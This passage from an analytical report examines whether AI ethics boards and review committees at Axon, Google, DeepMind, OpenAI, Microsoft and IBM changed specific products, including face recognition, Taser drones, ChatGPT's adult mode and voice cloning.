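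Smith had promised less than that, since his sentence ruled out sales but not development and let Axon decide when "at this time" had ended. Techdirt's *Axon Ethics Board Pulls Plug On Facial Recognition Tech* (2019) suggested that the company was waiting for the law to become settled, since San Francisco had just banned police from using face recognition.

On the four questions, the board clearly took a position on an identifiable feature, but it is less clear that Axon changed a deployment. The company had told the board that no staff were then working on putting face matching into a product. Axon gave up an option it had been weighing a year earlier, and nothing suggests that a release was close.

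### Licence plates and social media

In October 2019 Axon announced that its next dashboard camera would read licence plates automatically. The board published a critical report alongside the announcement, which Security Today's *Axon Brings License Plate Recognition Technology, and Self-Regulation, To Police Dash Cameras* (2019) described as unusual for a major security company. Its members worried about huge databases recording the movements of innocent drivers, and about police using the cameras to collect fines, mostly from poor people. According to Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*, they made 15 recommendations for getting the benefits of plate readers with less social harm. They did not ask Axon to stay out of the market.

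Axon went ahead with the camera, called Fleet 3, but agreed to adopt nearly all of the board's ethical recommendations about its development, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*. If Axon kept its word, it restrained how it built the product. The board plausibly caused this, because plate readers were already widely used and lightly regulated, which gave a new seller little outside reason to limit itself. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than the board's own staff had confirmed the changes.

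A smaller decision in 2020 provides better evidence. Axon Citizen lets the public send tips and evidence to the police, and Axon had designed a feature for capturing and submitting web pages and social-media posts as well. Board members raised concerns about the privacy of posts, faked videos and excessive policing, and about whether people who reported police misconduct could stay anonymous. In response, Axon disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

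In this case the feature existed, the board objected to it specifically, and the company changed its plans. There is no sign of the protests or city bans that make the face-recognition decision hard to interpret. However, the source is again the Policing Project, and the extent of the change is unclear. Members later described Axon as "withdrawing" the tool, but a feature that Axon disconnected from one service could have remained in another. How long the change lasted is also unknown. Even so, this is probably the best evidence that the board restrained Axon.

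Members were also proud that Axon trained its employees about unconscious bias, hired a vice-president of community impact and supported legislation on plate readers. These steps may have been useful, but they do not meet the test because none of them is a change to a particular deployment.

### The Taser drone

Smith had been thinking about armed drones for years. His 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, describes an imaginary shooting at a daycare centre in which software recognises the sound of gunfire, a small drone drops into the room and police fire its Taser by remote control, all within two seconds.

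Before the events of June 2022, Axon had brought the board a much more limited proposal, under which police departments would use a Taser-equipped drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. Members feared that police would misuse the drone or use force more often, and that the harm would fall mainly on communities that were already heavily policed, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). After more than a year of review, the board voted 8–4 in the spring of 2022 to recommend against even a narrow pilot study. Knowing that Axon could go ahead anyway, the board also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began work on a public report.

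In May, gunmen carried out mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was starting to develop a drone system for schools and other public places. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes drones that would wait in ceilings, inside cases like smoke detectors, until a teacher pressed a panic button and a trained pilot took over. The plan also relied on constant AI-powered surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

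The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Friedman, who chaired it, recalled in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that he "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the members. Axon's earlier discussions with them about Taser drones did not fulfil its promise to consult, because the new plan had a different purpose, different locations and a surveillance system that the first plan lacked.

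On Sunday 5 June, three days after the announcement, Smith said Axon was pausing the project and called it unfortunate that some members had "chosen to withdraw" before the company had heard their technical questions. The next day those members published their reasons in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The statement carries nine names, although some later news reports imply eight. The members had joined knowing they were only advisers, and Axon had rejected their advice before. This time, they wrote, the company had charged ahead in a way that struck many of them as "trading on the tragedy of the Uvalde and Buffalo shootings".

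The board advised Axon on two plans, a narrow pilot and a much larger plan for drones in schools. Nobody knows whether Axon would have followed the advice on the pilot, because it announced the larger plan first. Board members had pleaded with the company before that announcement, but Smith made it anyway.

The resignations may have led Smith to pause the project when the board's advice had not. He already knew that members were leaving, and publicly losing most of an ethics board is embarrassing for a company that sells to governments. But the proposal had also alarmed many other people, and their outcry might have been enough without the resignations. If the resignations did help, they put pressure on the company in the way Schuett and colleagues suggested public resignations could. The members could use that pressure only once, however, and afterwards had no access to the company's plans.

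Nine former board members remained concerned after the pause, and in January 2023 they published a report calling for accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision before any drone used force. In April Axon wrote that it still saw longer-term opportunities to put "less-lethal" equipment on robots. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which could produce a disorienting noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

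Axon also opposed a shareholder proposal to end the drone project. It estimated that police could have used a drone in place of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it analysed, but Axon gave no details when The Markup asked about the analysis. In September 2023, the company said it was still exploring an armed drone in research and development and had nothing for sale. On that evidence, the events of June 2022 delayed the project but did not end it. The purchase of Sky-Hero does not prove that Axon had resumed work on an armed version.

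### The council that replaced the board

Three months after the resignations, Axon merged what was left of the board with a community panel it had set up in 2021. TMCnet (2022) published the company's announcement of the new body, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. Its members are community leaders, restorative-justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. They advise Axon on ethics and racial equity in its products and help train its product managers.

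The council looks weaker than the board in several ways. It assesses only a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Axon calls it independent, but The Markup found in 2023 that one of the company's executive vice-presidents led it. The Markup also found no public copy of the council's operating principles and no public reports, though Axon later offered a year-end report for 2023. The old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website.

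The old board could not review every product either, and its members spent most of their time on a few subjects. The important difference is that outsiders can learn less about the council's work. Axon did not answer when reporters asked whether the council was advising on the armed drone, and it declined to make members available for interviews. Without a published position on a particular product, outsiders have nothing to compare with the company's conduct, so the council fails the test's first question.

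### The Edmonton trial

Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025. On 3 December, up to 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began wearing cameras that compared the faces they recorded with police watch lists. One list held 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent, armed or likely to escape. Another held 724 people wanted on serious warrants.

Edmonton Police Service was the first police force to test Axon's face-recognition cameras. The trial ran only in daylight and was to last until the end of the month. According to the service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), the system worked in "Silent Mode" whenever a camera was actively recording, so the officers received no alerts, and trained colleagues checked possible matches later.

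Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, gave three reasons for resuming: the technology had become much more accurate, rules for overseeing it were clearer, and police still wanted it. He also cited a survey in which 74% of American adults thought that face recognition could help to solve crimes faster. The trial was a deployment because the cameras were scanning members of the public, although Smith described it as early field research and "not a launch". Any restraint that began in June 2019 therefore ended after almost six and a half years.

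When Smith explained the original pause, he mentioned bias, accuracy and oversight but not the board that had raised these concerns. He wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, which leaves unclear whether the council supported the trial. He also confirmed that laboratory research had continued throughout the pause, although the board had asked Axon not to develop face-matching products.

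Axon's return to face recognition would not count against it if the company had met the board's conditions. The trial does follow some of the board's earlier advice. A person checks every match, and Smith said Axon had tuned the system to avoid identifying the wrong person, even if it sometimes missed someone on the list. The board had suggested that police looking for suspects should worry more about false matches than missed ones.

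The condition on equal performance is a bigger problem. Axon acknowledged in the Associated Press article *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. The board had said that this kind of disparity would have to nearly disappear before it would even reconsider. Axon may have reduced it considerably since 2019, but Friedman complained that the company had not published its evaluations. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much the technology has improved.

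Friedman complained that Axon had found a willing police force and gone ahead without enough public debate or independent testing, though he did not object to pilots in principle. He said the decision should not belong to police agencies alone and "certainly not" to vendors. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the police service, had reviewed the project in September and raised no objection to a test. But the public learned of the trial only a day before it began, and the police submitted their privacy assessment to Alberta's information and privacy commissioner that same day.

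The commissioner, Diane McLeod, said that the police needed her approval first. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* quotes her as saying that the law contains "no exception" for pilots. The police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment, not to wait for her response. Kate Robertson of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which the police commission's chair disputed. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called the trial probably the highest-risk algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

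Axon does not make its own face-matching software and had declined to name its supplier. In April 2026, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) identified the supplier as Corsight AI. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a "critical fault" had prevented any matching for a week, which led the police to ask for three more weeks of testing. At that point the commission's chair was still expecting a police report on the results before any further action. It is therefore not publicly known how often the system identified the wrong person, or whether its errors fell more heavily on some groups.

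In October 2026 Axon announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20% more battery life (Axon, 2026). The listed features do not include face recognition. The Pro version can scan a driving licence and search for warrants within seconds, which solves part of the problem in the board's first example, but not when the driver has left the licence at home. The new hardware weakens one practical obstacle to face matching that the board noted in 2019, when batteries could not support continuous scanning throughout a shift.

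### What caused the face-recognition pause

The state of the technology is enough to explain why Axon did not sell face matching in 2019. The software performed badly on moving cameras, the batteries were too weak for continuous use, and nobody at the company was building a product. Smith mentioned technological limitations when he announced the decision. But some other companies and police departments had gone ahead with face recognition despite its faults, so poor performance did not force every supplier to wait. Nor did it require Axon to make a public promise, since the company could have waited quietly for better software and kept its options open.

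Public pressure also came before the board's report. Civil-rights groups had protested in April 2018, and San Francisco had acted shortly before Smith's announcement. The Associated Press credits the board with leading Axon to abandon face recognition temporarily, but also says that criticism from civil-liberties advocates helped push Axon and large technology companies into pausing sales to police. The two influences are hard to separate because the campaigners addressed their letter to the board, which attached it to its report. Axon made its promise before IBM left the face-recognition business in 2020, so it was not simply following IBM.

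Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, told reporters in 2025 that it could add face recognition to body cameras but had chosen, because of its ethical principles, not to use it to proactively identify people. Axon's board had no authority over Motorola, so a supplier could evidently hold back for other reasons. But Motorola may have found it easier to wait while the market leader was also waiting.

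The timing of Axon's return to face matching also suggests that the board was not the only thing holding the company back. Axon waited three and a half years after the resignations, more than half of the whole pause. During that time the software improved, and by the end of it the Trump administration was trying to discourage American states from regulating AI. Either change could have made a trial more attractive.

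The board's most likely contribution was to turn an unannounced delay into a public commitment. Axon then had to explain itself when it returned to face matching, and journalists and critics could judge the Edmonton trial against a written standard. The commitment may also have lengthened the pause, since it outlasted the board that had asked for it. But there is no good evidence that Axon would otherwise have put face matching on its cameras before 2022, while the board was still in place. The board probably contributed to a temporary pause, but weak technology was probably the main reason it began.

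## Outside advisory panels at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI

Axon's board took positions on at least four products in four years, while Google's outside council lasted nine days and took no position on any product. Panels at DeepMind's health business and at OpenAI examined particular products, so their records are more useful than Google's for judging whether outside panels restrain companies.

### Google's external council

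Google's employees had changed its conduct before the council existed. In 2018 a staff rebellion forced the company to retreat from a military cloud-computing contract (Bergen, 2019, *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*). The contract, known as Maven, involved using AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded to the dispute by announcing its AI Principles that June.

The following March, Google created the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on difficult cases under the principles. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) gives face recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. The council was to complement Google's internal review process and meet four times in 2019, starting in April. Google planned to publish a summary of the council's discussions.

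Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, said the council would examine projects and report on whether any broke the principles. It would have no set agenda and no veto. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) quotes him as saying the reports would "help keep us honest".

The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. Two other appointments caused controversy on the first day. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and appointing her so soon after Maven seemed tactless. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics objected to her positions on gay and transgender people.

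Within a week one person had declined the invitation, and hundreds of Google employees had signed a petition to remove James. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying that it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment". The council had not reviewed any products, so the episode is evidence about how to choose a panel that people will accept, but not about whether a working council would have restrained Google.

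Google blames the circumstances. On that view, a campaign over one member destroyed a forum in which well-qualified outsiders could have questioned the company's plans. That may have been a real loss, even though the panel had no veto. Axon's board had none either, but critics could still hold Axon to the board's published advice on face recognition.

However, the petition was to remove James, not to close the council. Google could have replaced her, which would probably have angered conservatives, or kept her and faced more staff protest. It closed the council instead. A company that closes its council over a dispute about membership might as readily close one over an unwelcome report. This supports the view that the council was powerless from the start.

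The panel also had little left to restrain on face recognition, one of the subjects Google had named. Walker said at the launch that the company had already chosen not to supply the technology, for fear of misuse, so advice against selling it would only have confirmed that decision. A case like Google's lip-reading algorithm would have been a better test, because Google had released it despite worries about surveillance.

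A more careful selection process might have saved the council. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a special committee choose the first members. Such a committee could have revealed the objections before the announcement, when Google could still have changed the list quietly, but it would not have given the members any more power over products.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

Three years earlier, in February 2016, Google's London laboratory, DeepMind, had tried a more generous arrangement. It announced a panel of independent reviewers when it launched its health business, DeepMind Health. The panel covered only that business and was separate from the ethics board that followed Google's purchase of the laboratory.

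Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel himself. He said he wanted critical people who would "yell at us". Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. The panel explained in its first annual report (2017) that its members had signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda, and their only obligation was to publish a report each year.

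DeepMind gave the reviewers £50,000 a year, which they could spend on outside experts without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the extra. The reviewers were unpaid, as a sign of independence, but they warned that the workload made this unsustainable. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised the panel's access, budget and freedom to speak, and said other companies handling sensitive data should do the same.

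The reviewers could therefore find out and publish more than Axon's board, whose members had to keep quiet about abandoned products. But the reviewers could only make recommendations.

Most of their work concerned Streams, a phone app that DeepMind had developed with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. The app alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury, which can do serious damage before a patient has symptoms. It used a standard National Health Service (NHS) algorithm and no machine learning, so it was not yet an AI system. DeepMind's machine-learning projects, on eye scans and radiotherapy planning, were still at the research stage.

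#### The patient-data dispute

The most serious controversy began before the panel existed. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free gave DeepMind five years of identifiable information about 1.6 million patients to test Streams. *New Scientist* criticised the arrangement in April 2016, two months before the panel first met. DeepMind and the hospital signed a much better agreement that November. The panel was in place by then, but in its report it described the new agreement as a response to press criticism and claimed no credit for it.

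The reviewers commissioned a legal opinion on the data transfer. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so any data-protection problem was the hospital's legal responsibility. The lawyer also found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contract or breached confidence. The reviewers declined to comment further on data protection because reviewing the hospital was not their role.

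The day before the panel published its report, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data-protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Her ruling was consistent with the panel's legal advice about DeepMind's role. But the regulator, rather than the panel, established that something had gone wrong, because she could examine both parties to the deal. In response, DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data.

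#### What DeepMind changed

In its second report, published in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) revisited the problems it had raised a year earlier.

| Problem or request in 2017 | Position in June 2018 |
|---|---|
| DeepMind did too little to engage the public, especially about its links with Google | It had a user group of more than 50 patients and carers and had held a day-long summit, but it still explained its links with Google poorly |
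| It should publish all future contracts with public bodies | It had put two new hospital contracts online, as it had done with earlier ones |
| Security testers found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity | It had limited repeated login requests and was planning other fixes |
| Staff might start to ignore alerts if they received too many | It was beginning to let them choose alerts that matched their roles |

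The security fixes are the clearest result of the panel's work, because a firm the reviewers hired found the weaknesses. The fixes were small, though. DeepMind replied that other features of its design already reduced the risks, and that it was making the changes anyway to simplify future audits. The reviewers were also rather generous in accepting that DeepMind had dealt with the weaknesses, since DeepMind said in its reply that several fixes were still only planned.

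DeepMind changed its public engagement far more, starting a new programme of interviews and workshops in August 2017, a month after the reviewers had urgently recommended a strategy. The timing suggests that the reviewers had some influence. But the Information Commissioner's ruling came in the same month as their recommendation, and it also gave DeepMind a strong reason to regain the public's trust.

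The panel had less visible effect on how quickly Streams spread. In 2017 the reviewers worried that staff at other hospitals, who had not helped to design the app, would see it as one more computer system imposed on them. They wrote that this needed more thought before other hospitals adopted it. In 2018 at least three more hospital trusts were due to start using Streams, although DeepMind was still waiting for a peer-reviewed evaluation of its use at the Royal Free. The reviewers hadn't asked for a delay, so DeepMind did not defy them, but there is no sign that it cancelled or postponed a product because of the panel.

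Dominic King (2018) wrote on DeepMind's behalf in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' challenges made the company better. The table partly supports that claim, but the improvements were to products and practices that DeepMind intended to continue anyway.

#### Whether the promises would last

The 2018 report also set out 12 principles for DeepMind Health. Among other things, the company would not use its position to extract excessive profits from the public sector, and it would make sure that its systems worked with those of other suppliers. DeepMind agreed to let the reviewers judge it against the principles every year. This went further than many ethics bodies' published codes, because a named group would apply the principles to a specific company.

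The reviewers were already comparing DeepMind's promises with its projects. Its website promised that patient data would never be "connected to Google accounts or services", but a research project on breast scans was going to use Google's cloud storage. The reviewers thought the storage was secure and did not accuse DeepMind of breaking its promise, but they warned that some people would think it had and asked the company to explain the promise in simple language.

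The reviewers were more worried that a new chief executive or Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, might cancel such promises. Many of DeepMind's ethical commitments went beyond what the law required. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make them survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owner. According to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’*, DeepMind replied that it would work on several of the panel's recommendations and prepare a longer-term business model, though this would not by itself bind Alphabet.

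The panel had the same weakness, because it depended on DeepMind for its money and existence. In 2018 the reviewers agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside their annual report, and to let a DeepMind executive make the final decision on new members. The notice period was a modest concession, since the reviewers could still publish. Control over appointments was potentially more serious, though there is no evidence that DeepMind used it to replace its critics.

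### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members from fields including psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers. The company wanted advice on what healthy interactions with AI look like for people of all ages and how its systems should behave in sensitive situations.

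Some members had already advised OpenAI individually on parental controls for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), they helped the company decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager might be in distress, and they shaped the tone of those messages. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions, so the council was purely advisory.

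Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes his argument that restrictions meant to protect people with mental-health problems had made the chatbot less useful to many others. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the announcement surprised OpenAI's own staff, so the council probably had not discussed it first. Axon had also announced its plan for drones in schools without first letting its board review it.

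#### The council's advice

OpenAI briefed the council on the planned "adult mode" in January 2026. The details come from a *Wall Street Journal* report that The Decoder summarises. The members unanimously opposed the plan, arguing that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

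OpenAI's test results supported the concern about minors. At one point, its age-estimation software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate could have misclassified about 12 million of them. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports the company's reply that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be completely foolproof.

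OpenAI continued to develop the feature after the council objected. It had already moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March it postponed it again. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do.

#### Why OpenAI stopped

The council took a clear position on one feature, and OpenAI then postponed it without setting a new date. This is closer to restraint than anything on record for Google's council or DeepMind's reviewers, but OpenAI had many other reasons to postpone the feature.

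OpenAI's explanation for delaying ChatGPT's adult mode in early March did not mention the council. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, according to a statement reprinted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* links the delay to opposition from the advisers. Both explanations could be true, since a company that wants to drop a troublesome project can easily find more useful work for its engineers.

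The feature was also hard to build. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models sometimes produced scenes of incest or bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Some employees thought the project conflicted with OpenAI's mission. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a small gain, and The Next Web suggests that this objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths. In the same week, it announced that it was closing Sora, its video app, so it was also cutting back on consumer products unrelated to erotica. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports the opposition from staff and investors but does not mention the council.

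The timing only modestly supports the idea that the council caused the change. Adult mode had missed its December launch before the January briefing, and OpenAI kept working on it for weeks after the unanimous objection. However, the research OpenAI said it needed was about emotional attachment, one of the council's two main concerns. Employees had raised similar worries, including compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, so the concern may not have come from the council.

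The council may have had more influence on OpenAI's decision to shelve the feature once its advice leaked. The *Journal* published the members' warnings in March, after the first of that month's delays and before the decision. Investors who were already nervous could then read that the company's own experts had unanimously opposed the product, in memorable words. DeepMind's reviewers would not have needed a leak, because they had an explicit right to publish.

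On 6 September 2026, more than five months into the pause, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI has not promised to abandon the feature, and said in March that it still believed in "treating adults like adults". The council probably made the feature harder to defend, but investors, lawsuits and technical problems might well have stopped it anyway.

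## Internal review committees: reported refusals and staff accounts

OpenAI briefed its well-being council on adult mode after deciding to build the feature. Internal review committees usually hear about a product earlier, because their members are employees and can examine it during development. The companies themselves say these committees have also turned away paying customers, which no outside panel appears to have done.

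### How Microsoft reviews a project

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training unit for other businesses, follows a real request from a law-enforcement agency. The agency wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Microsoft handled the request in four steps:

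1. An employee recognised that the system met the criteria for a sensitive use and submitted all three purposes through a central tool.
2. The tool passed them to the local Responsible AI Champ, a colleague who promotes the company's AI rules in that part of the business. The Champ gathered the facts and assessed the risks with the customer and the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the programme.
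3. The Champ took the request to a working group of the Aether Committee, a body of researchers, engineers and policy experts that advises Microsoft's leaders.
4. The working group made a separate decision about each purpose.

The group rejected using the technology in traffic stops because it was too immature to prevent its mistakes from causing serious harm. It supported a trial inside the prisons, provided that people kept control of the system and that the customer trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the technology for anything else. Splitting the request let Microsoft refuse the most dangerous part and keep some of the business.

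The working group could also refer difficult cases to Aether itself, which advised the company's senior leaders. Those leaders made the final decision on novel, high-impact cases.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme began under Aether in 2018 and moved to the Office of Responsible AI the following year. In a May 2023 policy paper, Microsoft described a dedicated team that ends each review by setting requirements the project must meet before it can go ahead. A panel of experts from across the company advises on the hardest cases.

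The requirements bind the product team, but nothing in the published process binds the executives above it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice-president of AI, lead the Responsible AI Council that oversees the programme. A committee of the company's board of directors receives regular reports. Microsoft's leaders can therefore overrule a review, just as the company in the worked example could overrule its own board.

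The process also depends on employees reporting their own projects, including salespeople who may lose a deal by doing so. Microsoft makes reporting mandatory and trains its staff to recognise sensitive uses. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. These measures probably help, but the number of submissions does not show how many projects went unreported.

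### The committees at Google and IBM

Google's cloud-computing unit had two ethics committees when Reuters described them in 2021. One, known internally as Lemonaid, was a group of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who reviewed potential deals. The other, Iced Tea, was reviewing an existing product. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, ranked above both. It was unrelated to the similarly named external council that Google closed after nine days.

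IBM's AI Ethics Board had about 20 members, all department leaders. Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy officer, co-chaired it. The board was discussing products that barely existed yet, such as implants that connect computers to brains.

A committee of executives can stop a product without special powers because its members already run the business, whereas Axon's board and DeepMind's reviewers had to persuade somebody else. But executives are also responsible for revenue, and they can reverse a decision without explaining it to anyone outside the company. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that transparent and independent company committees could be better than any other solution, but did not think they were realistic.

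### Case counts and conditions

Microsoft's reviewers processed more than 600 cases between July 2019 and May 2023, almost 150 of them in the last eleven months. The monthly rate rose from about 14 in those eleven months to about 38 in the year to June 2026, but the two rates may not be directly comparable because Microsoft counted "case reviews" in the earlier period and "submissions" in the later one.

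Agents and similar autonomous systems accounted for more than 30% of the latest year's cases. Nearly 30%, or about 135 projects, were systems built for particular customers. About 28 of those were in healthcare and life sciences, and about 13 were in financial services. That year, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products through a separate process.

Refusals seem to be rare. According to Microsoft's training unit, reviewers advised teams "at times" not to proceed. The 2023 paper mentions declined projects but gives no number. Microsoft's published case studies usually end with a release under conditions.

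Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report, is a good example. Reviewers worried that it might include findings the radiologist had never made. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the developers responded to the reviewers' requirements by leaving the feature off by default and making a radiologist approve every draft before it entered a patient's record. Microsoft then tested it with more than 100 radiologists, who by the end accepted half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits. The approval step was more than a formality, since about a quarter of the drafts needed more work or were unusable.

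These conditions could count as restraint, but a company selling software to hospitals has strong reasons to keep a doctor responsible for the final text and might have done so without a review.

The same doubt applies to Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars in Microsoft's office software. After a sensitive-uses review, Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Cowork requires the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Business customers would probably have demanded a similar safeguard anyway, since an agent that emails the wrong people is both risky and a bad product.

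### The refusals on record

Outright refusals and long delays are better evidence, because the company gives up or postpones something it could sell. The table lists the main reported cases. The last column gives the most recent date on which a source confirmed the limit, so an early date does not mean the company later dropped it.

| Decision | Who made it | Limit last confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud declined to help a financial firm choose borrowers, October 2020 | Lemonaid | September 2021 |
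| Google held back new emotion-reading services, 2020 | Advanced Technology Review Council | September 2021 |
| Microsoft delayed and restricted its voice-copying software, fully released in February 2021 | Sensitive Uses panel | May 2023 |
| Microsoft refused face recognition for police cars and body cameras in California, by April 2019 | Sensitive Uses review | May 2026, as part of a wider ban |
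| Microsoft refused face recognition for cameras across a foreign capital, by April 2019 | Unclear | April 2019 |
| IBM declined to adapt face recognition for fever and mask checks, 2020 | AI Ethics Board | September 2021 |

None of the companies disclosed the value of any contract it refused. The only indication of the money at stake is Google Cloud's forecast that AI credit scoring would be worth billions of dollars.

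#### Lending and emotions at Google

Lemonaid rejected one client and then adopted a policy of declining all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could address the risk of discrimination. This meant a salesperson could not bring back the same kind of deal with a different bank.

The policy was explicitly temporary. The committee told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to develop credit products once research on unfair bias had advanced enough. A later launch would therefore contradict the committee's decision only if Google had not dealt with the bias.

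Legal caution could instead explain the refusal, since in 2021 the European Union was already preparing a law that would make companies vet AI systems for credit scoring. The refusal is still one of the more convincing ones, because the unit wanted the business.

Google's Advanced Technology Review Council held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. But Google had been selling a service since 2015 that sorted photos of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise, and Iced Tea did not start reviewing it until 2021. The council's decision was easier for Google to accept because blocking a new feature disappoints the engineers who proposed it, while withdrawing an old one also upsets customers who have built it into their own products.

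Microsoft has retired the Azure Face features that inferred emotion and gender from faces, according to a May 2026 version of its page *What is the Azure Face service?*. The same page still lists emotion among the attributes that the software can extract, presumably because nobody updated that paragraph. Microsoft says there that it made the change to prevent stereotyping and discrimination, but does not attribute the decision to a particular committee.

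#### Voice copying at Microsoft

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It could help people who are losing the ability to speak, but could also help someone impersonate a politician. The Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith before approving a full release in February 2021.

The approval required customers to apply for access, choose from a list of acceptable uses, and prove that the speaker had consented. Technical checks also helped ensure that the speaker took part in creating the copy. Microsoft reported in May 2023 that these controls were in place, and by then companies such as AT&T were using the product.

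This is good evidence that a committee slowed down a product Microsoft had already developed and wanted to sell. The delay was only partial, because the software went through several reviews as Microsoft gradually made it more widely available, and some customers may have been using it while the panel was still debating. The voices may also have improved during those two years, which would have given Microsoft a commercial reason to wait. The conditions are harder to explain commercially, since each one makes the product less convenient to buy, though fear of lawsuits over faked voices could account for some.

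The same concern came up again in 2024, when Microsoft added speech to its Copilot chatbot. The sensitive-uses review covered the risk that the system would imitate a real person, and the developers added a mechanism to block speech that differed too much from the voices Microsoft offered.

#### Police face recognition at Microsoft

Smith disclosed the California refusal at a Stanford University conference in April 2019. According to VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, the police agency wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that the software's mistakes would make officers hold innocent women and minorities more often than other people. Smith said Microsoft had also refused to put face recognition on cameras throughout the capital of a country that the non-profit Freedom House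 rated "not free". The company had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison.

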